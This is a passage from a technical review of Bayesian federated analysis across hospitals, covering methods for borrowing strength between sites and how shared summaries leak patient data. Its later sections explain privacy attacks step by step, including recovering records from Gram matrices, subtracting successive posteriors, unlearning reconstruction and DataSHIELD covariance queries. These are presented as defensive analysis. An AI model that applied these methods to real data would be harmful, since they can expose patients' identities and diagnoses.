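where Cₖ holds the covariances between βₖ and γ at site k. The second line adjusts each hospital's intercept to fit the shared coefficients. If the other hospitals' data raise the age effect, for example, the intercept usually has to fall to keep the hospital's average prediction right.

A site with its own intercept still benefits from other hospitals' data. In one of Jonker and colleagues' logistic regression simulations, a site with 100 patients had its own intercept. The site's local estimate of it typically differed from the pooled estimate by 0.44, while the BFI estimate differed by 0.07. But each extra parameter offsets some of the gain from combining the hospitals' data. If baseline risk depends mainly on the type of hospital, using one intercept per type instead of one per hospital preserves more of that gain.

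A variable such as the number of patients treated per year has one value per hospital, so no hospital can estimate the variable's effect from its own data. Jonker and colleagues leave it out of the local fits, let the intercepts differ between hospitals, and then fit a least-squares line to the intercepts against the variable. The slope of this line estimates the effect. With four hospitals, the line has only four points, and anything else that differs between large and small hospitals will influence it.

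The problem is harder when one hospital never recorded a variable that differs between patients. The network can't calculate the missing coefficient from that hospital's summary, or adjust the hospital's other coefficients to make them comparable with those from other sites. It has to drop the variable everywhere, leave the hospital out of that analysis, or have the hospital fill in the values with a model from elsewhere.

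A hierarchical model is a compromise between one shared value and separate values. It assumes that the sites' true coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Given those two numbers, the estimate for site k is

θ̃ₖ = (θ̂ₖ/sₖ² + μ/τ²) / (1/sₖ² + 1/τ²)

If the network mean is 0.4 and a site reports 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the site's adjusted estimate is 0.60 when τ, the between-site standard deviation, is 0.2 and 0.42 when τ is 0.05. The coordinator estimates τ from how much the sites' results vary beyond their own uncertainty, which requires a fair number of sites.

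### Discounting one outside posterior

A hospital with only one outside posterior can't estimate τ with any confidence and has to decide how much weight to give that posterior. Suppose the coefficient is the log-odds effect of a risk factor, the outside posterior has mean 0.4 and precision 100, and the local data give an estimate of 0.8 with precision 25.

The power prior raises the outside likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

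prior(θ) ∝ L_outside(θ)ᵃ × π₀(θ)

where π₀ is the prior from before either data set. The receiver first has to remove the outside site's own prior, as BFI does. For a normal likelihood, the power multiplies the precision by a, so a = 0.2 treats 500 outside patients like 100.

The table gives the results with a flat π₀. The last two columns show the root-mean-square error over repeated local samples, with the outside posterior held fixed.

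| Weight on outside data | Estimate (standard deviation) | 95% interval | Typical error if the local truth is 0.8 | Typical error if the local truth is 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full, a = 1 | 0.48 (0.09) | 0.30 to 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| a = 0.2 | 0.62 (0.15) | 0.33 to 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| None, a = 0 | 0.80 (0.20) | 0.41 to 1.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the true local value is 0.8, full weight gives a confident but wrong answer. The risk factor multiplies the odds by 2.2, but the hospital would report 1.6 with an upper limit of 1.9. Over repeated samples, fewer than one in 1,000 such intervals would contain the true value. If the true local value is 0.4, ignoring the outside data makes the typical error five times as large, and the hospital would need five times as many patients to match the precision of full weight.

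Giving the outside posterior full weight beats using the local data alone as long as the true local value is within about 0.24 of the outside mean. The interval check can't confirm that it is, because the check would detect a true difference of 0.4 only about 42% of the time, and one of 0.24 only about one time in six. Here the interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.84. It includes zero, but the lack of a significant difference is a poor reason to give the outside posterior full weight.

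A commensurate prior models the difference between the sites directly. It assumes that the local coefficient is normally distributed around the outside coefficient with standard deviation d, which increases the outside posterior's variance from 0.01 to 0.01 + d². With d = 0.2, the outside precision falls to 20 and the result is 0.62 (0.15), the same as with a = 0.2.

The two priors behave differently when the outside site is very large. If the outside posterior had a precision of 10,000, the power prior with a = 0.2 would still have a precision of 2,000, which would far outweigh the local data. The commensurate prior's precision could never exceed 1/d² = 25. The commensurate prior makes more sense if the concern is that the hospitals really differ, because adding outside patients doesn't make the hospitals more alike.

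Analysts can treat a or d as unknown and estimate it, but one coefficient at two sites contains very little information about either. The best-fitting d here is 0.33, and its likelihood is only 1.7 times that of d = 0. The answer therefore depends mostly on the prior for d. Past differences between similar hospitals are a better guide, and the analyst should choose the value before seeing the local result.

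### A prior that can give way

The robust mixture prior combines the outside posterior with a vague alternative:

prior(θ) = w × N(0.4, 0.1²) + (1 − w) × N(0.4, 1²)

Here N(m, s²) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. After seeing the local data, the analyst updates w by Bayes' rule, according to how probable the local estimate is under each part. Starting from w = 0.5, a local estimate of 0.4 would raise the weight on the outside posterior to 82%. A local estimate of 1.2 would cut that weight to 1% and give a combined estimate of 1.16, compared with 0.56 if the outside posterior had full weight.

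The local estimate in the example is 0.8, between those cases, and the weight stays at 50%. The combined estimate is 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.22, slightly larger than with no outside data. The mixture protects well against gross conflict, but it can't determine whether to use the outside data when the conflict is moderate.

An analyst who widens the vague part to be safe makes it less likely to take over from the outside posterior. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the vague part spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts 0.8 worse than the outside posterior does, and the weight on the outside posterior rises to 90%.

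### Rescaling another hospital's predictions

All these priors need a coefficient that means the same thing at both sites. Hickey, Williams and Hector (2022), in *Transfer Learning with Uncertainty Quantification*, drop that requirement. Their method, RECaST, takes any fitted source model and multiplies its score f(xᵢ) for local patient i by a random factor:

yᵢ = βᵢ × f(xᵢ) + noise, with βᵢ ~ Cauchy(δ, γ)

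For a yes-or-no outcome, βᵢ × f(xᵢ) is the log-odds instead. The Cauchy distribution is a bell curve with very heavy tails, centred at δ with width γ. If δ is close to 1 and γ is close to 0, the source model works locally without changes. The Cauchy distribution is used because, in linear models with independent, standard normal predictors, the ratio of the right local prediction to the source's prediction follows it exactly.

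The receiver estimates only δ, γ and, for a continuous outcome, the noise level, even if the source model is a neural network with millions of weights. It then averages over their posterior to get an interval for each new patient. Hickey and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the intervals reach their stated coverage in large local samples. They assume that the source coefficients are known and that the local site repeatedly observes one kind of patient. In their simulations, which relax both assumptions, 95% intervals from a linear source model contained 95 to 98% of new outcomes.

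RECaST's intervals are more reliable than its point predictions. *Transfer Learning and Survival Analysis Methods with Biomedical Applications* (Hickey, 2024) compares RECaST with ordinary linear regression on the local data alone, using 50 coefficients that differ modestly between source and receiver. With 20 local patients, the typical prediction error is 3.7 for RECaST and 18 for local regression. With 60, it is 3.6 for RECaST and 1.3 for local regression. More local data barely help RECaST because it can rescale the source's predictions but can't correct individual coefficients.

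The hospital test used eICU, a US intensive care database. Only 700 of 45,945 patients in 156 hospitals had shock (a dangerous failure of the circulation) on admission. Hickey and colleagues used all 700 and a random sample of 700 others. They assigned 80% of the hospitals to the source and split the rest between local training and test sets of about 80 to 130 patients each. They repeated this 300 times.

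The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with shock above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression on the local patients alone scored 0.606. RECaST came close to the source models' scores of 0.704 and 0.708 without access to the source data. A positive δ leaves the order of patients unchanged, so RECaST could hardly have ranked them better than its source did, but it does adjust the probabilities. Its prediction sets generally reached their stated coverage at levels up to 80%. Hickey and colleagues did not test higher levels because too few patients had predictions that confident.

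The design makes the task easier than real use in two ways. First, the source and the receiver each combined several hospitals, which averages out the peculiarities of any one hospital. Second, half the sampled patients had shock, compared with 1.5% in the full data. At the real rate, 100 local patients would include one or two cases, too few to estimate δ and γ.

Hickey also divided the patients by age, sex and ethnicity. RECaST's AUC was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than that of local logistic regression in three of the four groups, including 0.71 against 0.67 for patients who were not white. It was 0.01 lower among women, who made up 45% of the data and needed less help from another site. *Multivariate and Online Transfer Learning with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) extends RECaST to several outcomes and to a series of receivers, each of which passes on only its posterior for the similarity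 parameters.

### Treating another site's predictions as evidence

In *Transferring model structure in Bayesian transfer learning for Gaussian process regression* (Papež and Quinn, 2022), the source also sends predictions, but the receiver models how its own task relates to the source's. The source predicts outcomes for a list of inputs and sends the predictive means and covariance matrix. The receiver jointly models two unknown curves, f_S for the source and f_T for itself.

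Bayes' rule doesn't say how to update on somebody else's distribution without a model of how that distribution came about. Fully probabilistic design treats this as an optimization problem. The receiver writes down an ideal, which combines the source's predictions with its own posterior, and picks the permitted distribution closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

new posterior(f_S, f_T) ∝ local posterior(f_S, f_T) × exp(−D)

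where D measures how far the predictions implied by a candidate f_S are from the source's. For Gaussian processes, which are flexible curves whose values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, this has a simple form. The receiver adds the source's predicted means to its data as extra observations and uses the source's covariance matrix as their noise.

The weight a receiving site gives another site's posterior depends on how precise the source is and how closely the two sites' tasks are related. Take one point on each site's curve, with a prior variance of 1. If the curves have a correlation of 0.9 and the source's prediction has a variance of 0.1, the prediction removes 74% of the receiver's uncertainty. This falls to 7% if the prediction's variance is 10, and to 8% if the variance is still 0.1 but the correlation is 0.3.

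In simulations where the receiver knew the true correlation, the method did almost as well as a joint analysis with the raw source data. An earlier version by the same researchers did not transfer the source's uncertainty, and it did worse than using the local data alone when the source was noisy. The new version protects the receiver from a vague source, but only the receiver's estimate of the correlation protects it from a source that is precise but wrong.

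The test on real data used soil measurements rather than medical records. Papež and Quinn predicted cadmium at 100 places in the Swiss Jura from 259 cadmium measurements elsewhere and a nickel model fitted at all 359 places. The average error was 0.593 parts per million with cadmium alone, 0.528 with a joint model of the raw cadmium and nickel data, and 0.500 with the nickel model's predictions transferred to the cadmium model. The transfer probably beat the joint model because the nickel analysis could use a type of curve suited to nickel. The method looks promising for hospitals, but they would have to agree on a list of invented patient profiles for the predictions, and the covariance matrix for 359 profiles has 64,620 distinct entries.

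### Choosing partners by results

A hospital in a large network can also learn by trial which partners help. In *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers*, Seidi, Roy and Das (2026) use many-round federated learning without a coordinator. Each hospital keeps a Beta distribution for the usefulness of each possible partner. After averaging its neural network with a partner's, it measures the change in AUC on its own validation patients and converts that change to a score from 0 (a loss of 0.1 or more) to 1 (a gain of 0.1 or more). It adds the score to the first Beta parameter and one minus the score to the second. For example, a gain of 0.02 scores 0.6 and turns Beta(1, 1) into Beta(1.6, 1.4).

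Each centre adds a bonus to the averages of partners it has seldom tried, then proposes exchanges to the partners with the highest totals. If no partner looks better than neutral, the centre skips the round.

Seidi and colleagues tested this on deaths in intensive care, using the MIMIC-IV records of a single Boston hospital, which they split by care unit and two-year period into 230 simulated centres.

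| Method | AUC | Data sent, relative to plain averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each centre alone | 0.587 | None |
| Plain averaging | 0.755 | 1.00 |
| Plain averaging, last layer kept local, shorter numbers | 0.758 | 0.50 |
| Partner selection, full version | 0.758 | 0.09 |
| Partner selection, dissimilar partners only | 0.694 | 0.16 |
| Pooled data | 0.827 | Not applicable |

Partner selection saved a lot of traffic but didn't improve accuracy. It is unclear how much of the saving came from choosing partners well, because the full version also exchanges with one partner at a time, sends numbers in fewer bits, keeps two layers local and stops early. A comparison with gossip learning, in which centres exchange with random partners, would have separated these effects, but Seidi and colleagues did not run one. A centre's scores for its partners must also be very noisy, because an average centre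 has about 309 stays and, with death rates of 3 to 15%, roughly 9 to 46 deaths.

Filtering partners by similarity in size, death rate and chronic illness gave an AUC of 0.742, no better than the 0.748 of a comparable version without the filter. Restricting centres to dissimilar partners made results noticeably worse, even though 41% of the centres sat out in an average round. With 40 larger centres of about 2,000 stays each, plain averaging reached 0.813 and partner selection 0.793. All the centres come from one hospital with one record system, so the test includes none of the differences in coding and definitions that make real partners hard to judge.

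### What the FDA says about borrowing

Drug regulators face the same problem when a company wants to add outside data to a small trial. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (January 2026), covers Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion. Its examples include borrowing from earlier trials and between populations within a trial. In its announcement, the FDA said the methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where patients are few.

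The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* that companies must justify how prior data enter the analysis and show that those data will not bias the results. Any borrowing biases the estimate if the outside data differ from the local truth, so no company could meet the second requirement literally. A company can instead show how large the bias would be for each plausible difference. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks for something close to this when it discusses a trial's operating characteristics, meaning how often the design would reach a wrong conclusion under various assumed truths.

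The guidance is about drug trials, but a hospital in a network can produce the same evidence with little effort. It can simulate local data with true differences of, say, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 from the outside posterior, run the planned analysis on each data set, and record the error and coverage before looking at its own result.

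## What fitted parameters reveal about patients

Hospitals fit models to learn about people, so a model that revealed nothing about anyone would be useless. If a study finds that smokers get lung cancer more often, an insurer who knows that a customer smokes can conclude that the customer is at higher risk. This may harm the customer, but it is inference about a population, because the insurer would have reached the same conclusion if the customer had never taken part in the study. A leak is something an observer can learn about a person only because that person's record was in the data.

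The smallest leak is membership, the fact that a record was in the data. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that membership in a health data set can itself show that someone had a test or treatment for a condition. Every patient in Pazira and colleagues' study of salivary gland cancer had the disease, so membership reveals the diagnosis. The largest leak is reconstruction, where an observer recovers the content of the record.

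Some harmful inferences about a person are not leaks, because they would still be possible if that person's record were left out of the data. Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026), in *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, summarized the gene activity of blood donors as a few shared patterns. They could predict a donor's ancestry and sex better than chance from the donor's scores on those patterns. They count this as leakage, but most of these predictions would probably work just as well on people outside the study, because the main pattern varies with ancestry. Similarly, a dosing model for the blood thinner warfarin can help someone guess a patient's genetic variants, even if that patient's record was left out.

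### Who might look

| Observer | Numbers they see | What they may already know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | Every site's summary at full precision, unless encryption hides it | The model, the priors and the number of patients at each site |
| Partner site | The combined result, or the previous posterior in a chain | Its own records, and patients it referred to the other site |
| Analyst with a login | Answers to questions the analyst chooses | The list of variables and the size of the data set |
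| Later reader | Published coefficients, usually rounded | Often nothing, but perhaps a good deal about one relative or colleague |

Partner sites can learn more than the table suggests. In a parallel scheme with two hospitals, each can subtract its own contribution from the combined result to recover exactly what the other sent. With ten hospitals, the same subtraction gives only the sum of the other nine contributions. In a chain, the first site sends its posterior directly to the second. The two neighbours of any later site can together recover its data's contribution by taking the difference between the posterior it received and the one it passed on.

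### A table of patients inside a matrix

Every entry of a Gram matrix X'X is a total over all patients, so the matrix looks like a harmless aggregate. Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo (2026), in *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, give a counterexample from COVID-19 tests at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The cardiology site had three patients, and its Gram matrix for three yes-or-no variables was:

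| | Positive test | Male | Drive-through test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive test | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Male | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive-through test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When variables are coded as 0 and 1, each diagonal entry counts the patients with one characteristic, and each off-diagonal entry counts the patients with both characteristics. The site therefore had one positive test, one male patient and no drive-through tests, and nobody was both male and positive. Only one set of three records fits these counts, apart from the order of the rows: a female patient who tested positive, a female patient who tested negative, and a male patient who tested negative. Anyone who knows the male patient can therefore learn that he tested negative.

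Such recovery is to be expected at small sites. With three yes-or-no variables, there are eight possible kinds of patient. Two different sets of records can have the same Gram matrix and the same number of patients only if at least four particular kinds are present, so the matrix always determines the records of a site with three patients or fewer. If the variables are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, the matrix determines the records about 99% of the time with four patients, 53% with ten and 5% with 20. Hanada and colleagues simulated sites of 2 to 20 patients with up to ten such variables and also found that recovery worked best at the smallest sites.

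Real characteristics are rarely split evenly among patients. When a characteristic is rare, some kinds of patient are missing and the records stay unique at much larger sites. This uniqueness does little harm when every kind that is present has dozens of patients, but a rare characteristic usually produces a group of one or two. Small sites are also common. In the Philadelphia data, a quarter of the 70 sites had at most four patients.

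Methods such as BFI send estimates and their covariance matrices. In linear regression with known noise, the receiver can convert the precision matrix back into the Gram matrix, so these methods don't have the lower risk of reconstruction that Hanada and colleagues suggest. In logistic regression, each patient's term in the precision matrix is also weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Anyone who has the coefficients can calculate that weight for every kind of patient, so the weighting gives a very small site little extra protection.

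### Recovering the last record from a regression

At larger sites, an observer needs to know more to recover a patient's record. Balle and colleagues study an extreme case, an "informed adversary" who knows the fitted coefficients, how the site fitted them, and every record but one. They prove that this adversary can recover the remaining record exactly if the model is a linear, ridge or logistic regression with an intercept.

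The proof uses the condition that defines the peak of the posterior. Write x for a patient's characteristics, with a first entry of 1 for the intercept, y for the outcome and ŷ for the model's fitted value. For logistic regression, or linear regression with a noise variance of 1, and a normal prior with mean zero and precision Λ, the MAP estimate θ̂ satisfies

Σᵢ xᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) = Λθ̂

The adversary can calculate the right-hand side and every term on the left except the missing patient's, so subtraction gives x(y − ŷ) for that patient. The first entry of x is 1, so the first entry of the result is the patient's residual, y − ŷ. Dividing the other entries by the residual gives the characteristics. The characteristics and coefficients give ŷ, and adding the residual gives y. (The formula for y printed in the theorem reduces to y = ŷ when there is no penalty on the coefficients, which must be a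 misprint.)

For example, a hospital regresses length of stay on age for 100 patients with a flat prior, so the residuals sum to zero, as do the residuals multiplied by age. An adversary who knows the records of 99 patients finds that their residuals sum to −2 days and their residuals multiplied by age sum to −124. The last patient's residual is therefore +2 days and its product with age is +124, so the patient is 62 years old. If the model predicts a stay of 5.1 days at that age, the patient stayed 7.1 days.

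An adversary who can subtract every other patient's contribution can learn about the remaining patient whether or not the model overfits. A regression with two coefficients and 100,000 patients satisfies the same equations as one with 20 coefficients and 30 patients. A simple model of many people is therefore not safe just because it cannot memorize anyone, contrary to a common intuition.

Rounding the age coefficient to two decimals can introduce an error of up to 0.005. If the average age is 60, that would shift the sum of the 100 residuals by up to 30 days, far more than the missing patient's two days. A table in a journal is therefore much less useful to an adversary than the file a site sends to a coordinator, which usually has about 15 significant digits. Rounding doesn't guarantee privacy, though, because an adversary could still rule out many candidate records.

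Hardly anyone knows 99 of 100 patient records, and Balle and colleagues call their adversary unrealistic. They chose it because a defence that works against this adversary also works against anyone who knows less. In linear regression, however, the adversary needs only the totals of the other records, which an earlier posterior contains.

### Two posteriors that differ by one patient

In a linear regression with a noise variance of 1 and a prior mean of zero, the posterior's precision matrix A and precision-weighted mean b = Aθ̂ are

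A = Λ + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢ'

b = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

One more patient adds xx' to A and xy to b. Everything else, including the prior, cancels when an observer subtracts the old posterior from the new one. If x consists of 1 and the patient's age, the changes are

xx' = [[1, age], [age, age²]]

xy = (y, age × y)

Changes of [[1, 62], [62, 3844]] and (7.1, 440.2) therefore disclose a 62-year-old with an outcome of 7.1. The 1 in the top-left corner confirms that the hospital added exactly one patient. The remaining numbers are redundant, since 62² = 3844 and 62 × 7.1 = 440.2. If the noise variance isn't 1, it divides all these numbers, and the top-left entry shows by how much.

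Adding two patients at once is hardly safer. If their ages add up to 110 and the squares of their ages to 6,148, the patients are 62 and 48, and the two numbers in the change to b then give both outcomes. With three patients aged 62, 48 and 55, their totals also fit ages of 60, 58 and 47, or 63, 52 and 50, but a second variable could easily remove this ambiguity.

A hospital that shares an updated posterior every month may add only a few patients each time. Zhong and colleagues' chain is the extreme case, with one person added per update, though its reservoirs of draws somewhat obscure the difference between successive posteriors.

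Withholding the precision matrix helps less than it seems. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, look at two sets of coefficients, one from before and one from after a site deletes a record at the patient's request. Write β⁺ for the coefficients with the record and β⁻ for those without it. If C is the Gram matrix with the record included, plus any ridge penalty, then

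C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − x'β⁻)x

The right-hand side is the patient's characteristics multiplied by a single number, and the intercept entry gives that number. The observer doesn't have C but can estimate it up to scale from public data on similar people.

The observer's estimate of the matrix doesn't have to be very good. Suppose we add the 62-year-old whose outcome is two days above the prediction to 100 patients with an average age of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The intercept falls by 0.004 and the age coefficient rises by 0.0004. With the right matrix, the observer would calculate an age of 62 from these changes. If the observer's public sample has an average age of 61 instead of 60, the result is 63. But the changes are so small that rounding the coefficients to two decimals would usually hide them.

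When Bertran and colleagues tested membership inference on a single ridge regression of income data, it did little better than guessing. But when they compared linear regressions fitted before and after a record was deleted, they recovered that record almost perfectly. If the same people see both versions, a patient who asks a hospital to remove their data can therefore end up more exposed than one who doesn't.

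The method also works on a network in which a site trains only the last layer, an arrangement hospitals can use to avoid mismatched hidden units. For small photographs that a fixed formula had turned into 4,096 features, many reconstructions clearly resembled the deleted pictures. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that some models reveal a deleted record even to people who see only their predictions. The clearest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the outcome of the most similar stored record.

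### Asking 250 questions

The most precise reconstruction comes from DataSHIELD, free software that many European health studies use. Records stay on each institution's server, and approved analysts can send repeated commands but receive only summary statistics. In *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023) used DataSHIELD to recover 250 body-mass values with errors of at most 2 × 10⁻¹². The records were synthetic and came from a DataSHIELD tutorial.

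The attack uses ordinary algebra. The covariance between a hidden column of data and a column that the analyst supplies gives one linear equation in the hidden values, so 250 suitable columns give enough equations to solve for the values of 250 patients. Each answer covered all 250 patients and passed the software's checks on small groups, so no single answer looked suspicious. Adding random noise to the answers didn't stop the attack, because an analyst with unlimited queries can average the noise away. Huth and colleagues also carried out the attack in TensorFlow Federated, a framework for experimenting with federated learning.

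This attack does not work on a single release, because the site decides what to send and sends it once. A regression with five coefficients gives the receiver 20 numbers. If the site has 250 patients with four characteristics each, there are 1,000 unknown values before counting the outcomes, and a vast number of data sets would produce the same 20 numbers. This argument relies on there being too few equations to solve for the records, so it fails when the site is tiny, when the variables have only a few possible values or when the observer already knows most of the records.

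Methods with more than one round fall in between. In BFI's extra round, each site returns another 20 numbers, which give the slope and curvature at a point the coordinator picks. DataSHIELD's own regression function returns the same two quantities at every step until the fit converges. The analysis needs only a few such answers, but a dishonest coordinator could ask for many more, so sites should agree on the number of rounds beforehand and refuse any extra ones.

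Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, including Huth, report in *DataSHIELD* (2025) that the software's default setting now blocks functions that known attacks of this kind use. An institution has to choose a stricter setting to also block the functions that let an analyst compare two subsets differing by one row. They add that an attack in several steps leaves a pattern in the server's log, while a single-step attack would look like normal analysis. The only remedy for a single-step attack is to fix the function it uses.

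Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues (2026), who use DataSHIELD in *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD*, accept that a malicious analyst could recreate some individual data. But the servers permanently log every command, so the institution could identify the culprit and bar that person, or even everyone from the same employer. The researchers know of no such attack on DataSHIELD. They say the protection comes mainly from organizational safeguards and controlled outputs, not from a formal guarantee.

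The threat of sanctions is probably a good deterrent for researchers, whose careers depend on access to data, but it is less effective against someone who steals a researcher's password. The absence of known cases is weaker evidence, because an institution notices an attack only if someone examines the logs, and in 2025 Avraam and colleagues still described automatic real-time monitoring as work in progress. Huth and colleagues object that if security depends on trusting the analyst, the hospitals might as well pool their data. That goes too far, because an analyst who has to work through a logged server can do less harm unnoticed than one with a copy of the records.

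### Telling who was in the data

Membership inference usually assumes a less well-informed observer, who has the released model and one person's record but none of the others. The observer checks whether the model fits that person unusually well. Performance is usually measured by the AUC for telling members from non-members, where 0.5 again means guessing.

Faes and colleagues measured this for 261 blood donors, 162 of them with lupus. Each site summarized its donors as ten patterns of gene activity, each made up of 16,500 numbers. The observer then tested how closely those patterns could reproduce a given person's profile.

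| Release | Membership score |
| --- | --- |
| One site's patterns, 130 donors per site | 0.61 |
| One site's patterns, 20 donors per site | 0.98 |
| Patterns from each site, without secure aggregation | 0.906 |
| Merged patterns only, with secure aggregation | 0.609 |
| Each donor's own scores | 1.000 |

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the coordinator see only the combined result. Faes and colleagues modelled its effect without running the cryptography. Group size probably also explains the improvement from 0.906 to 0.609. They divided the donors evenly into members and non-members, so the merged patterns came from about 130 people, and a single site with 130 donors has the same score. If so, secure aggregation helps by hiding small groups inside a larger one, and it would do little for two sites with ten donors each.

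Parameters fitted to small groups leak more because each patient has more influence on them. In a linear regression with p coefficients and n patients, a patient's own outcome determines, on average, a fraction p/n of that patient's fitted value. With five coefficients, that is 4% for 130 patients and 25% for 20. Patients with unusual characteristics have more influence than average. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) notes that the records a model leaks are often outliers. Patients with rare diseases are therefore likely to be at greater risk.

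The same paper explains that researchers now judge the risk by how many members an attack can identify while wrongly flagging very few non-members. An AUC averages over everyone, so it can hide a few people whom the attack identifies with confidence. As a rough illustration, if the membership scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same spread, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 1% identifies about 3% of members at an AUC of 0.61, 32% at 0.906 and 72% at 0.98.

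Even at the last figure, the attack would wrongly flag some people. If an observer tested 1,000 people, 20 of whom were in the data, it would flag about 14 of those 20 and ten others. The observer would also need each person's gene profile, which few outsiders have. A partner hospital that treats the same patients is a more realistic threat. However, Faes and colleagues tried only one standard attack and warn that 0.609 is not a worst-case limit.

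These results depend on overfitting, but Balle and colleagues' theorem does not. An observer who has only the target's record must rely on the model fitting people in its training data better than others. One who knows the rest of the data can fit the model with and without the target and see which version matches the released one. A low membership score therefore shows that a model is fairly safe from strangers, but not that it is safe from a partner who holds last month's posterior.

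### Medical neural networks

Networks have far more parameters than regressions and can fit individual patients much more closely. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) treats membership inference as a serious threat for clinical models. In the standard attack, the observer trains imitation models on other data to learn how a network's confidence differs between patients whose records were used to train it and patients whose records were not. The paper cites work showing that the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new patients limits how well ordinary membership inference can work. It also warns that the standard attack can seriously underestimate leakage, so a hospital shouldn't treat a low score as proof that a model is safe to share.

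Better attacks keep appearing. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) probes a network's internal layers instead of just recording its confidence, then passes the result to an existing membership test. On several sets of ordinary images, this identified substantially more members at low false-alarm rates. The attack needs the network's weights, which sites exchange in federated learning.

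*Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) tests whether a generator of medical images was trained on a particular slice of a scan, but not whether it was trained on any image from the same patient. The risk to the patient could be higher than the risk measured for one slice. If a test scored 0.55 on each slice and a patient had 50 slices that gave independent evidence, the combined score would be about 0.81. Slices of one scan resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller.

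The other problem is that members and non-members may come from different hospitals or scanners. An attack can then score well by recognizing the scanner, without detecting membership. The image study therefore fits separate classifiers to measure how much these differences contribute to the attack's score. Any hospital that commissions a membership test should ask for the same check.

Balle and colleagues show that reconstruction is also possible, at least for an informed adversary. They trained thousands of networks that differed in a single image, then trained another network to reconstruct that image from the weights. The table gives the average squared error of the reconstructed pixels for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The baseline in the first row uses the most similar image the adversary already had.

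| What the adversary has | Digits | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most similar known image | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Final weights and starting weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Starting weights and the final network's raw outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Final weights, but not starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The networks had barely overfitted. Their accuracy on new images was within one percentage point of their training accuracy for the digits and within five for the photographs. The attack still succeeded, but only when the adversary knew the random weights from which training started. A hospital that trains a network alone can easily keep those weights secret, but this is impossible in ordinary federated learning, where the coordinator sends every site the same starting weights, or when a hospital fine-tunes a public model. The networks and images were small, and the adversary knew all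 the other training images, so little can be inferred from these results about what a stranger could extract from a network for chest scans.

### Posterior draws and point estimates

Against an informed adversary, a single random draw from the posterior is safer than an exact estimate. Balle and colleagues observe that if a site's fitting procedure involves no randomness, such an adversary can determine whether a patient's record was included by fitting the model with and without it and looking for an exact match. Releasing a random draw prevents this test because it rules out an exact match.

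The protection weakens as the list of draws grows. Suppose a hospital estimates an average from 100 patients with a known noise level, then adds a patient whose outcome is two noise standard deviations above the average. The posterior mean moves by about 0.2 posterior standard deviations. The randomness of a single draw hides that shift, but the average of 10,000 independent draws is accurate to 0.01 posterior standard deviations, so anyone comparing the lists from before and after would see it clearly.

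A long list of posterior draws also reveals the posterior's spread, which a point estimate doesn't. Here the new patient raises the precision by 1%. With 10,000 draws in each list, the sampling error in the change is about 2%, too large to detect it. With a million draws, the number Zhong and colleagues used for each hand-over, the error is 0.2% and the change is easy to detect.

A long list of draws therefore leaks more than a point estimate. If the posterior is normal, the list leaks slightly less than an exact mean and precision matrix. For other shapes it may leak more, because the draws also convey the shape. These are calculations for a simple model, not measured attacks, and they assume that the draws are unpredictable. When one analyst writes the script for every site, the script often fixes the random seed so that others can reproduce the results. An adversary who has the script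 and all the other records can then reproduce the draws exactly, so their randomness gives no protection.

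## Limiting the leak with disclosure rules, encryption and noise

Hospitals can reduce what a shared summary reveals by refusing to release certain outputs, which takes very little effort. Encryption takes more coordination but leaves the results unchanged. Adding random noise makes the results less accurate, but it is the only one of these defences that gives a guarantee against an observer who already knows almost every record.

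### Rules about what may leave

DataSHIELD's default disclosure rules are a good example of the defence that takes the least effort. According to Avraam and colleagues, the software blocks any table with a non-empty cell of fewer than three patients, any subset of fewer than three rows, and any regression with more parameters than 0.33 times the number of patients. It also withholds residuals and fitted values, which ordinary statistical software returns.

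Under the last rule, a regression with five coefficients needs at least 16 patients. A site with three patients can't fit even an intercept, so the rule would have blocked the Gram matrix from the cardiology clinic in the previous section.

Each institution sets its own limits, which analysts can see but not change. Avraam and colleagues say that many data holders require at least 5 or 10 patients per cell, but that a rare-disease study may need a minimum of 1, which switches the rule off. Patients in such a study, who are the easiest to identify, then have the least protection.

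Outputs that pass the disclosure rules stay exact, so the rules disadvantage only small sites. At least a quarter of the Philadelphia sites were too small to fit more than one parameter.

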